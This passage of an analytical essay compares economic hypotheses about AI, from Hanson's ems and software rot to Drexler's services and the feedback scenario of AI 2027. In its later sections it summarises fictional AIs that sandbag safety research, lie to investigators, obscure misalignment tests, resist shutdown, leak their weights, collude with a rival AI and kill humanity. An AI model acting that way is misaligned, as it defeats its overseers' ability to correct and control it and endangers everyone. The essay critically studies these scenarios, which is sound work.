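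Hanson announced the award in *AI As Software Grant*, where he said he would sketch rough production functions (formulas for how much output a given mix of inputs yields) for different kinds of software. He would put these into standard economic models to see what happens as the software sector slowly grows to take over the economy. As a partial answer to his funder's worry, he challenged anyone who expects future software to differ from that of the past seventy years to state the difference in terms that engineers or economists would recognise. He promised to try to stretch his framework to fit the most common suggestions. One reader pointed out that today's software is capital, like a wind tunnel or a printing press, but a full AI would be labour, as an em is. A model of the transition therefore needs some way for software to pass from one category to the other.

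The book does not seem to have been published. Open Philanthropy listed the book's progress among its questions for follow-up, but its grant page reports no results, and there seems to be no public record of a finished analysis or of the comparison with ems. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, interviewed Hanson in September 2019, a few months after the budget period ended. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that he had spent the last few years on data about the automation of American jobs.

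That work did come out as Scholl and Hanson (2019), *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, which looked for signs that automation had begun to depart from its past trend. As Hanson explained in *Automation: So Far, Business As Usual*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, they used 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of job were between 1999 and 2019. The 25 most useful job features predicted over half of the variation, and the strongest predictor was whether the speed of equipment sets the pace of the work. Neither average automation nor the set of features that best predicted it changed significantly over the period. Changes in automation didn't predict changes in pay or employment. *Economics Letters* later published a much shorter version. Hanson complained in *No Recent Automation Revolution* that this version had received no media attention. He didn't mention the grant when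 he announced the study, so it is unclear whether the grant paid for it.

These results fit a world in which software takes over tasks in small steps. But Scholl and Hanson admit that the experts' standards may have drifted, in which case automation may have increased greatly without showing up in the ratings. They also concluded that workers have little to fear if a revolution does come, which goes too far. Pay and employment didn't respond to the small changes of those two decades, but that is weak evidence about how they would respond to large ones. The data also end before companies began selling chatbots built on large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text.

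### Many tools and small steps

Hanson told AI Impacts that the key to being smart is having many tools, none of them fully general, which is why he expects AI to come by accumulating them. In industry, schooling and competition between nations, most of the value comes from many specific tools and relatively little from the most general ones, and he doubts that intelligence is an exception. If he is right, improving any one tool improves the whole only a little.

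He pictured the brain as 100,000 lines of code, with perhaps 100 of them taking up 90 percent of the volume because they run most often. Someone who understood those 100 lines would know what the brain was doing most of the time but still couldn't build one.

Hanson's other evidence comes from the history of innovation. In every academic field, a few papers attract many citations but account for a fairly small share of the total, and the distribution is similar across fields. The best locomotives have also improved fairly smoothly since about 1800. Hanson has argued along these lines since before 2010 against Yudkowsky, who expects much larger jumps. Citations are only a loose measure of how much an idea improves a machine, though. Hanson suggested a more direct test, varying a system's overall design separately from the effort that goes into it to see how much the design matters. A design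 that improves performance by 10 percent would hardly affect when human-level AI arrives, but one that improves it a hundredfold could suddenly put one team far ahead of everybody else.

Small steps make it harder for one maker to pull ahead, because rivals can match each step, but they don't guarantee that there will be many makers. Copying software costs almost nothing, and users tend to choose products that others already use, so a few firms have come to dominate markets such as operating systems and web search without any breakthrough in mind design. In the proposal, Hanson assumed a world with many makers and did not derive it from the small steps.

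### Code that gets harder to change

Old software tools become harder to use for anything new, so tools don't simply accumulate. Hanson calls this rot. In *Why Does Software Rot?*, he defends the hypothesis that the more a system has been adapted, the more fragile and harder to adapt it becomes. Eventually programmers throw it away and write another. He told the podcast host Damien Filiatrault in *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025) that refactoring, or reorganising code without changing what it does, only delays this.

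Rot puts a price on keeping software as well as on writing it. Suppose a program costs R to write, and the yearly cost of adapting it rises by c with each year of its age. A firm that rewrites the program every T years then pays on average:

cost per year = R/T + cT/2, which is lowest when T = √(2R/c)

If, for illustration, R = $800,000 and c = $25,000, the firm should rewrite every eight years, and it pays $200,000 a year. If better tools cut the cost of writing by three quarters, to $200,000, the firm should rewrite every four years, and its yearly cost falls only by half, to $100,000.

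In 2015, the computer scientist Daniel Lemire disputed the hypothesis that old software becomes unusable. His example was Linux, an operating system whose core Linus Torvalds wrote for one type of personal computer. Programmers have updated it heavily ever since, and it now runs much of the internet and underlies Android phones. Lemire judged modern Linux to be thousands of times more flexible than the original. He also argued that if old databases and web servers became unusable, each start-up would need millions of dollars to write new ones.

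Hanson replied by distinguishing content, which people can add or change without disturbing the rest of a system, from architecture, which is everything else. Linux could grow for decades because its architecture suited a stable problem. When a new environment requires a different architecture, the owners of a large system mostly have to start again.

This seems broadly right, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test, since one can say of any program that lasts that its architecture happened to suit the problem. A reader on Overcoming Bias added that some designs lose flexibility as people fit things to them, while others never had enough. Programmers rewrite software in both cases, so frequent rewriting doesn't prove that software rots.

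Another reader objected that neural networks don't rot. Most small changes to a hand-written program break it, so it is hard to turn one working version gradually into a very different one. A network still works at each intermediate stage, so training can gradually adapt it to a new task while preserving much of what it learned from the old one. Hanson answered that networks still have some architecture, though less of it, and that they had not yet been applied to systems as complex as those in which people see rot.

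The evidence since then is mixed. Developers adapt trained networks to new tasks by training them further, as the reader expected. They also retire networks and train replacements with a new design, which looks like Hanson's rewriting, although better chips and more data would be reason enough to start again. If networks don't rot, tools would accumulate faster than Hanson's study of past software suggests.

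### A transition that people can watch

Software is worth buying long before it reaches human level, so each advance can help pay for the next. In the earlier example, each extra hour that software cut from a case saved the client $100 at the lawyer's old rate, and some of that money can go into another tool. People can also track software's progress through prices, sales and jobs for years beforehand, which makes this transition easier to forecast than the arrival of ems.

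The last steps could still be abrupt. If software does a fraction f of the work on each case, one lawyer can handle 1/(1 − f) times as many cases, which is twice as many when f is 50 percent, ten times as many at 90 percent and a hundred times as many at 99 percent. Once software does everything, the number of lawyers no longer limits the number of cases. Steady progress in automating tasks can therefore look explosive when measured by output, provided clients want that much more legal work.

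Demand matters just as much for pay. Hanson told Filiatrault that programmers who became ten times more productive should earn far more, because demand for software is almost limitless. In the wage formula from the lawyer example, cutting the human hours to a tenth multiplies the wage by about 3.2 if the elasticity of demand is 2, but cuts it to a tenth if the elasticity is 0.5. Higher pay would attract more programmers, which would undo some of the rise over time.

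The table compares the two worlds. Hanson's own version of the right-hand column isn't public, so most of its entries are inferences from the assumptions in his proposal.

| | Emulated brains | Accumulated software |
|---|---|---|
| What people copy | A whole person, with skills and habits | A tool that does one task or a few |
| Value of partial success | Very little | Enough to sell at every stage |
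| Pace of the transition | Sudden once ems are cheap | Gradual, task by task, perhaps faster at the end |
| Who earns | Owners of capital; ems earn little more than their hardware costs | Owners of tools and machines, and workers whose tasks remain, if demand is strong; buyers gain from lower prices |
| Who controls AI | Many firms and clans (partly assumed) | Many makers and users (assumed) |
| Effect of age | Minds grow less flexible, so firms go back to younger copies | Code rots, so firms rewrite it |

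The entry on who earns doesn't show how earnings change over time. A paralegal who mostly searches documents may lose the job early, while a trial lawyer's pay may rise for years and then fall when software can run a trial. In the em world, both would start competing with copies of the best lawyer at about the same time.

### Would human-like software keep its jobs?

In *Can Human-Like Software Win?*, Hanson objects to the common expectation that computers will eventually beat human minds at nearly every job, because the competition so far has been unequal. The software in human brains is stuck in biological hardware, while other software moves to better machines all the time. When both kinds run on the same machines, each job will go to whichever does it better. Ordinary software would benefit from its long history on computers, and brain software from fitting language, firms, law and government.

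In August 2017 Hanson polled his Twitter followers, and only a quarter expected human-like software to lose badly to the kinds of software that people write now. Those who expected it to lose were mostly counting on new categories of software. He found this odd, because the usual reasons for expecting human-like software to lose, such as human biases and unreliable memory, apply just as well when it competes with familiar software. He concluded that his followers simply believed that a lot would change. A poll of one economist's followers is weak evidence of what experts think. His funder had also worried about a new category, and a victory for human-like software over familiar software would not rule that out.

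*How Does Brain Code Differ?* gives Hanson's fuller account of the competition between ordinary software and brain software. The skull has very little room, so evolution couldn't keep adding new code and had to merge and reorganise what was there. Over a very long time, this produced code that is well integrated and slow to rot but hard to split into parts. Programmers have plenty of empty memory, so they write new modules and join them loosely. Hanson therefore expects ordinary software to win small, self-contained tasks that change quickly, and brain software to win tasks that depend on many others. In a law firm, software might check citations while an em (a brain emulation) decides whether to settle.

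Hanson suggested testing this account on code written by other code. He predicted that such code would rot even faster than code written by people, because a modular program can't give its output much overall coherence. A programmer among his readers agreed, and mentioned code that tools generate from a database's layout, which programmers regenerate whenever the layout changes and never edit by hand. Code that rots quickly can still be worth buying. In the rewriting example, code that costs a quarter as much to write and rots twice as fast costs about $141,000 a year, well under $200,000.

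Large neural networks cause a bigger problem for this account. Hanson describes brain code as densely connected, parallel, robust to local damage and hard to break into useful pieces, with no separation between memory and processing. Nearly all of that is also true of large neural networks. In the same post he wrote that data analysis produces only "a few parts" of artificial code. If networks share the strengths he attributes to brains, they can compete for the tangled tasks he expects ems to keep, and unlike ems, they already run on manufactured chips. Open Philanthropy's worry that advanced AI might be unlike other software therefore looks well founded.

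### What the 80 percent is conditional on

*Why Age of Em Will Happen* goes further and puts a number on the competition. Hanson starts with old technologies. People still walk and still build with wood, but asphalt carries most road traffic and nearly everyone who can afford to cool a building in a hot country uses air conditioning. An old technology survives, he argues, when the average advantage of the new one is small compared with how much that advantage varies from use to use. His argument is verbal, but it can be put as a formula. If the advantage follows a bell curve across tasks, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the old technology keeps this share of them:

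share kept = Φ(−μ/σ)

Here Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The old technology keeps about 16 percent of the tasks when the average advantage is one standard deviation, and about 2 percent when it is two.

Software's average advantage over human brains, μ, keeps growing because computer hardware improves and brains don't. Copying brains onto the same hardware would remove that part of the advantage. Hanson expects ems to take back many of the jobs that humans had recently lost to computers, and he says his scenario stays relevant even if ems earn only 10 percent of world income. If tasks are weighted by income, the formula gives ems at least that share as long as other software's average advantage over them is below about 1.3 standard deviations. The two scenarios Hanson meant to compare might then both happen, with ems arriving after a long period of accumulating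 software.

Hanson bases his 80 percent estimate on this argument, and he offered to take bets on the estimate at even odds. His written claim covers only the first D doublings of the economy after ems become as cheap as the median human worker. He predicts that within that time there will be a period when more than X percent of world income pays for em work, and that the book will be a useful guide during that period.

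If ems never become that cheap, the period never begins and nobody can test the claim. Someone who accepts the 80 percent but gives cheap ems only an even chance of ever arriving should therefore put the chance that the book proves useful in this way at 40 percent:

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

Hanson also left D and X open, so nobody could settle a bet until the two sides had agreed on both numbers. The claim is easy to satisfy at X = 1 and demanding at X = 50. The argument also presumes that no one team will invent general AI through a few key insights. He considers such an invention "pretty crazy", though not impossible. A reader who takes it more seriously should lower both the 80 percent and the chance that ems arrive before other software has taken all the work.

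### Services without a single mind

The engineer Eric Drexler developed a related hypothesis, which he calls comprehensive AI services, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. A service performs a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing part of a chip, using limited time and resources. Developing a new service is also a task, so once services can do that, the collection can meet almost any demand, including new ones. The collection would be as general as a human mind, but no program in it would need goals that last beyond its current job.

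Drexler expects researchers to automate AI research itself, one task at a time, and progress could then become very fast even though no system rewrites itself. His hypothesis resembles Hanson's in how people build AI but allows a much quicker transition. It also raises different worries, because a translation service has nothing to gain by escaping, whereas an em has a person's aims and might resent its employer.

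The main objection is that competition will favour agents, meaning systems that pursue a goal over many steps and act without waiting for approval. The independent writer Gwern Branwen argued this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), before Drexler's report came out. A tool that only recommends a trade is slower than a system that makes the trade, and a system that acts can also learn from the results. Drexler accepts that people could build powerful agents out of services, but replies that most of the economic value doesn't require such agents. A city that wants a bridge needs designs, cost estimates and safety checks, which are all bounded tasks, and officials can choose between the designs with little effort. He adds that if a dangerous agent appeared, people would already have very capable services to help them deal with it.

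The reply works well for bridges, where a decision takes months anyway, and badly for trading or computer security, where anyone who waits for a human check loses to faster rivals. The same general models now translate, draft contracts and write code, so the services rely on a shared system more than the picture of many separate tools suggests. That alone doesn't refute Drexler, since a general model can still do bounded jobs. His hypothesis fails to the extent that customers prefer to give a system a broad goal and let it work unsupervised.

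### AI as a normal technology

Hanson and Drexler both say more about how people build AI than about how they use it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, concentrate on use in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they allow for AI to have very large effects, but they expect those effects to take decades. They intend "normal technology" as a description of AI today, a prediction about its future and a recommendation about how to treat it.

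They distinguish four stages: the invention of AI methods, the development of products, the adoption of those products by users, and diffusion, in which organisations, laws and habits adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after they had rearranged their buildings and trained workers in new ways.

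Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to be slower still in areas where mistakes are dangerous. Their example is a sepsis prediction tool that the health-software company Epic sold to hospitals. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in use it missed two thirds of cases and produced many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting that somebody had noticed the illness. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to test similar tools for a long time before adopting them.

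As machines take over tasks, Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI by specifying what it should do, monitoring it and checking the results. Wages would then depend on how much supervision people want to pay for, a factor absent from both Hanson's em scenario and his example of lawyers' software.

Critics answer that human-level AI, unlike electricity, could redesign a factory. A system that does everything a remote employee does could fit into an existing job without any rearrangement, write its own training materials and plan the rest of the reorganisation. New firms could also use AI from the first day and take customers from firms that were slow to change. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits lie outside the technology. Courts still have to decide who is liable, and regulators still want evidence from real patients. Organisations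 can learn much of what they need to know only by trying things in the world, where errors have serious consequences and experiments take time.

Ems would face only some of the same limits. A firm can put an em lawyer into a lawyer's job with hardly any reorganisation, since the em already knows how firms and courts work, whereas software that does half of the job forces the firm to redesign the other half. Slow diffusion would therefore widen the difference in pace between the two worlds.

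The reply is convincing for medicine but much less so for writing software, where programmers can test code in minutes and easily discard it if it fails. The limits on diffusion are probably weakest inside an AI laboratory, because its researchers are the first users of their own tools and can reorganise their work around them without waiting for customers or regulators.

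## What follows if AI speeds up its own development?

If AI systems do AI research, and better systems do it faster, each advance shortens the wait for the next. This is the feedback hypothesis. It implies that a small lead may become a large one, because the laboratory with the best system also makes the fastest progress. People who hold this hypothesis often expect the process to end in superintelligence, AI much better than the best human at every mental task.

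### The 2008 debate

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about the hypothesis in a long series of blog posts, later published as the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI that improves itself very rapidly.

Hanson began by imagining a company, UberTool, that plans to develop a set of tools that help improve one another. It would put them through many rounds of improvement in private, selling almost nothing until its costs were low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He said that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that at most three in history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

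The closest real case Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart saw what computers could do long before others did, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had seen a modern computer.

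Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak. He distinguished the process that makes improvements from the thing it improves. Evolution produced cats, but cats hardly ever improve the way evolution works. People invent sciences with brains that have stayed the same since the first farmers. An AI that could rewrite its own code would be improving the same system that makes the improvements. Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. The distance covered grows linearly at constant speed, but exponentially if the speed is proportional to the distance already covered.

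He expected such a system either to stay flat or to explode, depending on whether it passed a threshold. A simple sum shows why a threshold might exist. Suppose that each unit of improvement enables the system to find r further units:

total improvement = 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r), if r is less than 1

With r = 0.5 the system ends up with two units, and with r = 0.9 it ends up with ten. If r stays at one or above, the sum grows without limit. A slightly better system can therefore behave very differently from its predecessor, and the fact that many earlier systems stopped improving doesn't prove that the next one will.

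### How technical premises decide who holds power

Early in the debate, Hanson listed what determines how far the best competitor pulls ahead. Lumpy designs, where quality depends on a few crucial choices, widen the gap. So does cumulative advantage, where each win makes the next one easier. The gap narrows when information leaks, when competitors share standards, and when they need each other's products. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, but farming and industry had many winners. Hanson attributed the shift to many winners mainly to information leaking more easily.

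Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list. He added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input, and thought this explained why human brains took over and Engelbart didn't. The two men largely agreed on which quantities matter, but disagreed about how large they would be for AI.

| Technical question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | What it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
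| How lumpy is progress? | Many small insights from many people | Self-redesign is a break with all earlier progress | Whether rivals can match the leader step by step |
| Do innovations spread? | They leak, and rivals copy them | Projects with different values have little reason to share | Whether many firms and countries gain |
| How large is the first mover's lead? | Small compared with the world economy | Possibly large enough to take over the world | Whether one system's goals matter to everybody |

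The social forecasts follow from these answers, and neither requires an unusual theory of politics. If Hanson is right, an AI that behaves badly is a problem for its owner and its customers, and competition and law can deal with it much as they would a badly run company. If Yudkowsky is right, the goals of the first system to pass the threshold matter more than any law.

In a 2023 post, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes at length, Hanson expected a transition of roughly a decade at some point in the next few centuries, after which the economy might double every few months or faster. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes his view as gradual, like the path from gears to steam engines to railways, which can make it sound like a forecast of slow change. He disputes that one small venture could outgrow everyone else put together. He wrote that such a venture would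 have to keep its key innovation from its rivals throughout the period of explosive growth, and that its AI would have to manage enormous problems of internal coordination and pursue plans of its own.

The critic answered that a superintelligent system could build an economy from scratch and easily coordinate itself. Hanson replied in the comments that a system is superintelligent only after it has outgrown the others, so superintelligence can't explain why its owners failed to notice and control its early growth. This is a good point against the critic, but another reader gave Hanson a better answer. Developers have no reliable measure of dangerous capabilities and no rule that stops training when a model passes some level, so they could miss the early growth of even a fairly ordinary system.

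The underlying disagreement is about evidence. Hanson extrapolates from past changes in economic growth, using concepts that economists have tested for decades. His critic prefers to reason from causes. The critic argues that nobody would use growth trends to predict what a 100-megaton bomb would do to New York, and that they may be just as poor a guide to a self-improving AI. A post on Econlib (2013) took the opposite view, that observation teaches us more about the world than imagination. Hanson complained that his critic rejected his rates without offering any others. The complaint was fair, since an argument from causes can show that an intelligence explosion is possible without showing whether it would take a week or a century.

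### From coding assistants to automated research

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, does offer rates. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who leads the nonprofit research group, wrote the scenario with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it livelier. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. The team chose 2027 as the most likely year for superhuman AI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. In July 2025 they moved the median another year and a half later.

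The scenario uses a research multiplier to measure this feedback. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier covers only better algorithms, which the team says account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from growth in computing power, which AI does not speed up at first, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only about five times faster.

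| Date in the scenario | System | Ability | Research multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Codes very well, but is bad at long tasks | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Almost matches top experts at designing and running experiments | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Does any coding task as well as the best human, faster and more cheaply | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | Does most of the research; the best people still help with planning and judgement | 10 |
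| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Does AI research better than any human | 50 |

Coding comes first because a computer can quickly check whether a program works. Judgement about which experiments are worth running, which the team calls research taste, is harder to train because results take longer to arrive. But once Agent-3 can do all the coding, OpenBrain uses it to build large numbers of practice problems that train this judgement.

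Agent-3 also improves through a method called iterated distillation and amplification. OpenBrain first uses extra computing power on a problem, by letting the model think for longer or running many copies together, and keeps the best answers. Then it trains a new model to reach those answers directly, and repeats the process with the improved model. DeepMind used a version of this method to train AlphaGo to play the board game Go, whose rules determine the winner. The scenario assumes that by 2027 models can judge less clear-cut work well enough for the method to succeed there too.

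The team dates each milestone by estimating how long people alone would take to reach it from the previous one, then shortening that time to account for the multiplier. For example, if people would need four years, a constant multiplier of 25 reduces this to about two months.

By the same arithmetic, a small lead can become a large gap in ability even if the leader gains no time on its rivals. A one-month lead equals six weeks of ordinary research on algorithms when the multiplier is 1.5, and more than four years when it is 50.

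In this scenario, leaks don't let rivals catch up. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, and give them to DeepCent, China's leading AI company. By August DeepCent is still two months behind and moving at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has 10 percent of the world's AI computing power and OpenBrain has 20 percent. Hanson's argument from leaky information applies well to ideas and files, but not to data centres, which rivals can't copy.

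### One vote and two endings

In September 2027 OpenBrain finds signs that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and OpenBrain could check the model's honesty only in a few narrow areas. One sign is that Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when engineers add random noise to the model, which suggests it had been holding back. Someone leaks an internal memo about this to the *New York Times*, and the White House responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of officials and company managers. The committee has to decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4 while DeepCent is two months behind.

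In one ending the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and in the other it votes 6–4 to slow down. If it continues, Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most of the US government, and it and its Chinese counterpart urge their countries to arm. In 2029 the two AIs negotiate a peace under which Consensus-1, a system they design together, replaces them. In 2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everybody with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories.

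If the committee slows down, OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 communicate. Researchers question isolated copies, get contradictory lies, and shut the system down. They then train Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can read. Safer-1 speeds up research less than Agent-4 did, with AI Futures Project giving it a multiplier of 20 rather than 70. To protect the shrinking lead, the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to transfer most of the computing power of five other American companies to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power rises from 20 to 50 percent.

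| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | OpenBrain stays ahead but loses control of its own AI | OpenBrain takes over its American rivals' computing power, and their heads join its leadership |
| States | The United States and China arm, then hand decisions to AIs that neither controls | The US government shares control of a single merged project |
| Jobs | Mass job losses in 2028, softened by generous payments; most remaining work is pretence by 2029 | A few payments to displaced workers in late 2027, while AI research continues under closer human control |
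| Who sets the goals of later AI | Agent-4 and its Chinese counterpart | The Oversight Committee |

Jobs barely matter to the decision. In October 2027, just before the endings diverge, AI does a quarter of the remote work that existed in 2024, but it has also created new jobs, and unemployment has risen by only one percentage point in a year. By then OpenBrain is making a year's progress on algorithms every week. People watching the labour market would see very little warning, whereas under the accumulated-software hypothesis it is one of the best places to look for one.

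Power becomes concentrated in both endings. The vote determines who holds it, and rapid research has already left few other candidates. The team wrote that the slowdown ending was not a recommendation, but in July 2026 it published a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the proposal would spread power across more companies and countries, which is nearly the opposite of the merger in the scenario.

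### What changes if the rivals are one month behind?

By early 2026 several companies were competing for the lead, so the AI Futures Project looked at what would happen if none of them pulled away. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) keeps the dates of *AI 2027* but makes two main changes. OpenBrain's American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, start 2027 only a month behind it, and Agent-4 resists when it faces being shut down. Kokotajlo admits that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" in the original slowdown ending, which he considers a flaw.

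Competition pushes the companies to sell powerful models earlier. A NeuroMorph model removes a safety check from a hospital's medication software, and four patients die, so the public is already angry when the memo about Agent-4 leaks. NeuroMorph and Elaris merge, and the government orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, the Elaris model, to test each other for misalignment. Agent-4 obscures the results, but the president has it shut down anyway. Elara-3 is less capable, but with it the United States gives up less than most countries would. China still takes the lead for a while. The government later sells most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, so OpenBrain loses out in the forced merger.

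Agent-4 has meanwhile let Chinese hackers steal its weights. It forms an alliance with DeepCent's model and later puts its own weights online for anyone to run. More than a dozen countries that fear American dominance start using it, and some give it control of weapons. After Iran attacks an Elaris data centre with drones, the AIs make a deal that humanity survives. A public treaty shuts down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power for some months. A secret agreement gives three quarters of space to the two misaligned AIs and leaves the rest, along with Earth, to Elara-3 and the humans it serves.

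This resembles a controlled experiment, in which researchers change one thing and hold everything else constant. But two things changed, and the comparison covers only two of the four possible combinations:

| | Agent-4 accepts shutdown | Agent-4 resists |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals three to nine months behind | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Missing |
| Rivals one month behind | Missing | The 2026 scenario |

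So no difference in the outcome can be attributed to closer competition alone or to Agent-4's resistance alone. To separate their effects, someone would have to write at least one of the missing scenarios. AI Futures Project also acknowledges three smaller changes: alignment is slightly easier, the US government is more competent, and the AIs are more persuasive. Five yes-or-no differences give 32 combinations.

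The confusion affects the most important result, that humanity has a trustworthy AI on its side. Suppose each company has a 20 percent chance of building an aligned system, independently of the others. With one company, humanity has a 20 percent chance of getting at least one aligned system, and with three companies it has a 49 percent chance. But if alignment were easier, so that a single company had a 49 percent chance, the result would be the same without any competition. Having three companies is also more dangerous, because the chance that at least one builds a misaligned system rises from 80 percent to 99 percent. The scenario's lead writer says Elaris succeeds partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team.

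Some links are easier to trace within the story. The government could hardly hand OpenBrain's computers to Elaris if Elaris had no capable model, and Agent-4 wouldn't spread around the world if it accepted being shut down. Even these links only reflect what the writer finds plausible. He chose the version in which the treaty holds largely because it was easier to model, and Kokotajlo finds the sequence a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic.

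The ending also resembles the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, with another Consensus-1 enforcing an agreement between AIs. The writer tried two other endings but ran into problems with both. He can't tell whether the resemblance shows something real about such situations or only a lack of imagination. It isn't strong evidence of something real, since he took the idea of Consensus-1 from the earlier scenario. Still, close competition among companies in the scenario did not produce the lasting competition among many actors that Hanson expects.

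### Where the feedback might fail

Research needs experiments as well as thought, and experiments need chips. Suppose a share s of the time that research takes today cannot be shortened, and AI does the rest v times faster. Then:

research multiplier = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/v)

If the fixed share s is 10 percent, the multiplier stays below 10 however fast the AI thinks. A multiplier of 50 requires s to be under 2 percent. In March 2027, when Agent-3 has automated coding, the multiplier is only 4, which is consistent with s being a little under 25 percent. For the multiplier to reach 50 six months later, s must fall by more than nine tenths in this simple model.

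AI Futures Project replies that its multiplier already includes the time spent on experiments. In September OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. Together they equal 15 million researchers, but they speed up progress only 50 times because the company is short of computing power. The team took this limit seriously, but its reply doesn't show that 50 is the right number. Better AI could replace the human judgement that makes up part of the fixed share in March, and better judgement could reduce the number of experiments. The remaining experiments would still have to run on the same chips, and it is hard to see why they would take less than 2 percent of the original time.

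Returns may also diminish, with each discovery harder to make than the last, so that r in the earlier sum falls below one. Yudkowsky answered that natural selection, acting on our ancestors with roughly constant force, didn't need exponentially more time for each step towards human intelligence. He called this kind of argument mere analogy. The analogy is weak, because we can't infer from evolution's steps up to the human level how hard the steps beyond it are, or how hard any of them are for an engineer.

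*AI 2027* gives a better reply. It accepts that returns diminish but argues that faster research reaches the limits sooner. Suppose the cost of training a model of a given ability halves every year under human research. With a multiplier of 100, it would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before progress levelled off. Five to ten years of progress would then take 18 to 37 days, and the model would end up between 32 and about 1,000 times cheaper to train. On this account, diminishing returns limit how far an explosion goes more than how fast it starts. OpenBrain can then reach superintelligence only if those limits are very high or if it develops a new kind of system with higher limits. In the scenario it develops such a system, Agent-5, and this is one of the scenario's least certain steps.

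The team estimates that AI would take a year to go from doing most of an engineer's job to surpassing everyone at everything, but thinks it could take up to five times longer or shorter. If it took five years, rivals, courts and regulators would have much more time to react.

Even a superintelligence would need factories to change the physical world. In *AI 2027*, it runs special economic zones that produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. *AI 2027* estimates that a fully robotic economy would double in about a year, and faster while it could still buy supplies from the human economy. It notes that a car factory makes roughly its own weight in cars in under a year, and that governments quickly converted car factories to build tanks and planes in the Second World War. It also suggests that much faster growth is possible later, because insects can double their numbers in weeks.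 The car factory is a poor guide, because cars don't build factories and a tonne of car is much easier to make than a tonne of chip-making equipment. As with Hanson's machine shops, the economy can grow only as fast as its slowest essential part.

### Copied workers with different owners

Copying makes labour abundant in this world, as it does in the em world. A company trains one worker and runs hundreds of thousands of copies, at whatever speed it can pay for. The economy grows far faster than today's, and people who live on wages need some other income. Perhaps surprisingly, the em economy grows faster. Hanson estimates that it doubles about every month, while the robot economy in *AI 2027*, where research speeds up the most, takes about a year to double.

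Ems and copies of Agent-4 are very different. An em remembers a human life, may own property, and belongs to one of perhaps a thousand competing clans. Copies of Agent-4 all come from one training process at one company, which pays them nothing, so the company's owners keep the earnings as long as they stay in control. An em's values come from a person others could get to know before the scan, while Agent-4's come from training that its developers can't fully check. If one copy of Agent-4 turns out to be untrustworthy, the rest probably are too.

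The two worlds also differ in whether anyone can redesign a mind. Hanson's analysis covers only the time before people can usefully reorganise ems, so it stops roughly where the feedback world begins. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 works out how its own network functions and rebuilds it as Agent-5 within a couple of months.

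## What do economic models predict under each hypothesis?

Economists can model rival AI hypotheses with the same equations, because each hypothesis implies something different about what machine workers can do and what they cost. Ems compete for every job at once, accumulated software competes for one task at a time, and AI that speeds up its own development gets better or cheaper at an increasing rate.

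### A ceiling on wages

Suppose a machine does a job exactly as well as a person and costs r dollars an hour, and employers can get as many machines as they want at that price. No employer will pay a person more than r, so the wage w has a ceiling:

w ≤ r

If the machine costs $100 an hour today and the cost halves every two years, then after t years:

r = 100 × 2^(−t/2), which reaches $10 when t = 2 × log₂(10) ≈ 6.6 years

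This affects a lawyer on $100 an hour at once. A clerk on $20 is unaffected for more than four and a half years, and then faces the same ceiling as the lawyer. Someone who does three times as much work in an hour as the machine can earn up to 3r, but this only delays the fall, since that ceiling also reaches $10 about 3.2 years after r does.

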